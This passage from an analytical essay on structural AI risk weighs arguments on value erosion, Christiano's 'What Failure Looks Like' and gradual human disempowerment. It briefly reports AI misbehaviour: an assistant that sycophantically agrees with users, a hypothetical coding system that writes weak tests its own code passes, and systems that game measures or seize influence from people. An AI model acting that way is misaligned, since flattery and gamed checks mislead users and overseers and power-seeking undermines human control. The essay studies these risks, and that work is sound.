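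Hammond and his co-authors distinguish these three failures by the incentives of the AI systems, not those of the people who build and use them. The two kinds of incentive can be connected, since companies under pressure may release systems that nobody has tested together, but either can exist without the other.

The table gives two cases for each term. The cases in the middle column are not structural because one actor's malice or carelessness explains them.

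| Term | Covered by the term but not structural | Structural but not covered by the term |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk (International AI Safety Report) | One careless company's medical chatbot gives millions of people the same bad advice | Two secret military programmes skip tests to beat each other, before anyone uses AI widely |
| Systemic risk (EU law) | A terrorist uses a leading model to design a pathogen | A specialised program finds a state's missile launchers, and the state prepares to fire early |
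| Accumulative risk | A ruler spends decades using AI to destroy every institution that could resist him, until one crisis brings society down for good | Two frightened governments start a nuclear war in an afternoon |
| Multi-agent risk | One careless company's delivery robots block one another and an ambulance | Rival carmakers all cut testing, and a car crashes with no other AI system involved |

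### Risk factors and existential risks

The nuclear example raises the question of whether a structural risk can itself be existential or can only make some other catastrophe more likely. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that increases existential risk indirectly, such as a war between great powers. Such a war might well leave survivors who could rebuild, but it would also encourage governments to develop more dangerous weapons and stop cooperating against other threats.

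A risk factor can deserve as much attention as the catastrophe it leads to. Dafoe compares this to cancer, where policies that reduce smoking can do more good than investing in chemotherapy. He mentions social media as a possible factor, because a democracy whose citizens no longer agree on basic facts may handle the development of advanced AI badly.

A simple calculation shows how large such an effect could be. Suppose the world suffers one severe shock every ten years, and each shock has a 0.1% chance of causing an irreversible collapse if institutions are strong and a 5% chance if they are weak. Over 50 years, the total risk is about 0.5% with strong institutions and 23% with weak ones. The shocks are the same in both cases, so the weakness of the institutions accounts for the whole difference, even though in this example it never causes a collapse without a shock.

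Kasirzadeh's accumulative route fits this description well, with manipulation and surveillance as risk factors and the cyberattack as the trigger. She thinks the usual idea of an existential catastrophe excludes such routes, and quotes Ord as saying he means "a single decisive event" and not a combination of events. But most writers define existential risk by what humanity loses and whether it can get it back. A slow process could pass a point of no return without anyone noticing when, and that moment would be decisive even if nothing dramatic happened.

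A structural process would therefore be existential in itself if it led to permanent loss without a war, a pandemic or a hostile AI system. There are at least three arguments that this could happen. One is Dafoe's account of how competition erodes values, and another is the first part of Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. The most detailed is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose their influence over society step by step as AI replaces them.

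### Value erosion

Dafoe starts from the familiar idea that developers in a race cut corners on safety, and extends it to anything else that people value. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Protecting a value such as privacy or equality can make a company or country less competitive.
2. When competition becomes more intense, those who want to stay in it sacrifice more of the value, and the others drop out.
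3. Over time, the companies, countries or AI systems that remain are the ones that gave up the most.
4. The result becomes permanent.

A commenter objected to the second step, arguing partly that competition can reward safety. When it does not, customers may not want the extra safety. Only 2% of buyers took seat belts when Ford offered them for an extra $27, so carmakers that left them out were giving customers what they wanted. The commenter also doubted that competition was to blame for the loss of privacy, because governments, which face little direct competition, and consumers who preferred cheaper services had both eroded it. In the commenter's view, competition causes too little safety only when the harm falls on third parties.

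Dafoe replied that he was concerned with safety that does not help a company win, since safety that does was never in danger. He agreed that harm to outsiders can make a race much worse, but argued that competitors can waste what they value even without it. His example was the all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays, including those who lose. If two companies compete for a prize worth 100, in the standard solution each bids a random amount between 0 and 100. Each bid averages 50, so together they spend an average of 100, the whole value of the prize. If they bid their employees' free time, the employees lose it and neither company gains on average.

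The reply is convincing about the second step, but a wasteful contest is not an existential catastrophe. The fourth step is the most doubtful, because people have often restored what competition took away, for example by limiting working hours. Dafoe suggests that competition could spread "forms of life" that lock in bad values, but does not explain in detail what would stop people from reversing the change.

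Shah and colleagues suggest that a dictatorship made very stable by AI surveillance might stop them, as might a world in which everyone relies on the same AI assistant for moral decisions. In both cases, one actor or system has become dominant and competition has largely ended, so the outcome would depend on what the winner wanted as well as on the race. Christiano replied to Critch that looking after people would cost a very rich economy little, so those who did it would not fall far behind. That reply would apply here too if competition continued.

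### Getting what we can measure

Christiano's essay describes two kinds of failure. In the first, as Kulveit and colleagues quote him, machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", which could lead to "a slow-rolling catastrophe". The second is more dramatic and is a fairly standard story about misalignment, in which AI systems that seek influence eventually take it from people.

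It is easier to train an AI system to achieve something measurable, such as fewer reported crimes, than something hard to measure, such as less crime. At first, improving the measure also improves what people care about. As systems become more capable, they find ways to do the first without the second, perhaps by discouraging victims from reporting crimes. People notice some of these failures and introduce new measures, which the systems also learn to satisfy. Companies and governments that use such systems outperform those that rely on human judgement. Eventually people can no longer understand or steer what is happening, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

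Small versions of this problem already exist. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which users told an AI assistant whether they liked an argument and then asked for its opinion. The assistant agreed with the user's view 80% of the time, possibly because the people who rated its answers during training preferred agreement. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, developers reward a programming system based on how many of its code changes they accept, and it learns to write mediocre tests that its own code can easily pass.

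The step most open to doubt is that people will keep failing to correct the measures. The economist Robin Hanson objected that Christiano was describing a problem economists have studied for decades, in which an employer cannot fully check an employee's work. Hanson saw nothing in that research to suggest that the problem becomes disastrous when the employee is cleverer than the employer. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the same research in 2020 and found that its models rarely include a weak employer with a far more capable employee. The research is therefore poor evidence against Christiano, but it does not support him either.

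Better technology might also weaken the argument. Shah and colleagues want to use AI to help people supervise AI, so that they can learn about a plan's side effects before approving it. If this works, goals that are now hard to measure will become easier to pursue. Otherwise, the people in Christiano's story will be using AI systems they cannot check to judge whether other systems are doing what they want.

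The first part of Christiano's essay is only partly about structural risk. Competition explains why companies and governments keep using systems they do not fully trust. But a system that improves the measure at the expense of the goal is misaligned in Shah et al.'s sense, because the fault lies in its training. A technical fix would probably prevent most of the harm, even if competition stayed just as intense.

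### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues try to show that people could lose control even if each AI system does what its users ask. One of the co-authors is David Krueger, who had earlier claimed that most existential risk from AI is structural. Their argument has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and the state now serve people's interests fairly well, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought in order to function.
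3. If AI supplies the work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Loss of influence in one system leads to losses in the others.
6. People can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. This gives people much influence over what the economy produces, although nobody planned this. Companies that keep close human oversight of AI may lose business to companies that do not. People also have less reason to spend years learning a skill if they expect AI to replace it, so expecting automation helps bring it about.

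Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while workers' share of income falls from 60% to 6%. Workers earn as much in total as before, but they have a much smaller share of spending power. This is relative disempowerment, though it might look like prosperity. Disempowerment becomes absolute if people can no longer meet their basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

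The argument about the state is similar. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them a reason to educate people and grant them rights. Some governments that live on oil revenue pay less attention to their citizens because they do not depend on them for taxes. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would be in the same position. If it also had automated police, it would not need to worry about officers refusing orders, and it could stop protests before they grew.

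Culture has had a natural limit, because an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and fairly harmless example, "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. Even Llama 3.1, another company's model, would adopt the personality after a few lines of prompting.

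This would be a structural risk under two of the definitions discussed earlier, because people and institutions follow their own incentives, nobody has to intend the result, and anyone who refuses to take part loses ground to those who don't. Shah and colleagues cite the argument when they list gradual loss of control as an example of structural risk, though they add that their examples may not all count as severe harm. Kulveit and his co-authors could accept that people would have plenty of time to act, as DeepMind's definition requires, but deny that the time would help, because people would gradually lose the means to act.

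Gradual disempowerment also differs from accumulative risk because it can happen without a trigger or a collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* combines the two. It defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of disruptions that ends when a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But in the pathway it then describes, AI takes people's jobs until they cannot afford to survive. Someone watching for signs of a crash could miss this outcome, because the economy might grow throughout.

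### Whether people would lose control for good

The rest of the argument depends on the third step, which is open to doubt because people may keep their influence after institutions stop needing them. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived. Most countries also protect pensioners who will never work again, although pensioners can vote and have relatives who work. These examples suggest that laws and habits can outlast the dependence that helped create them, but they don't show that laws and habits would last for centuries in a country where hardly anyone was needed.

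Whether relative disempowerment would be existential is also debatable. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would be an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources to the ends it chose. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live might not call this a catastrophe. Absolute disempowerment is more clearly existential, but more has to go wrong for it to happen. Critch, whose Production Web ends in extinction, is more pessimistic. In a 2024 statement that Kulveit and his co-authors quote, he put the chance that humanity gradually hands over control and then dies out at 50%, which, like his earlier figures, was a personal estimate.

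Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed what was happening and tried to stop it, their remedies may weaken them further. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would protect people from poverty, but they would depend on the government for their living while it no longer depended on their taxes. They would have to trust the government more while having less power over it. Companies that profited from replacing workers could also spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising to keep the law in their favor.

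People might instead keep their influence by owning shares in the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue against this with Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who had most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, so the example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

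Shulman's reply to Critch, that aligned AI would help people coordinate, also applies here. Kulveit and his co-authors answer that aligning each system with its user is not enough, because society could drift away from what people want even if every system followed its instructions. Yet one remedy they propose is AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with the pace of events. They seem to accept, then, that aligned AI could help, provided somebody builds it for this purpose and institutions listen to it.

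Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as passive. Technological change has often led to organised opposition. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, for example, and film and television writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions.

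The charge is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries and asks when corrective feedback would stop working. It is fairer to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest mainly to explain why an automated police force could suppress it. They do say that people can still intervene, and they list measures such as limits on what AI may own and mandatory human oversight of important decisions. But they expect such limits to be stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more companies gain by evading it.

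Each side has some historical support. The machine-breakers were soon defeated. The writers won limits on the use of AI, but the studios still needed them, and a strike has little force against an employer who can do without the strikers. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when people still have economic power but may not yet see much reason to use it.

Differences between countries also give some hope, because a country that kept people in charge would show others that it could be done. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such countries would fall behind, leaving the strongest economies where people had the least power. That would be dangerous if the stronger countries used their advantage to coerce the rest, but otherwise a slower, more humane economy could survive beside them, as many small countries now survive beside much more powerful neighbours.

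Jedlička still sees a possible danger in what he calls a "social singularity", a sudden break in social life that people's expectations of advanced AI could cause before the technology itself arrives. He imagines a society split between those whose living depends on AI and those whom it has displaced. Resistance might then prevent a permanent loss of human influence, but through a violent conflict that would itself be an existential risk factor in Ord's sense.
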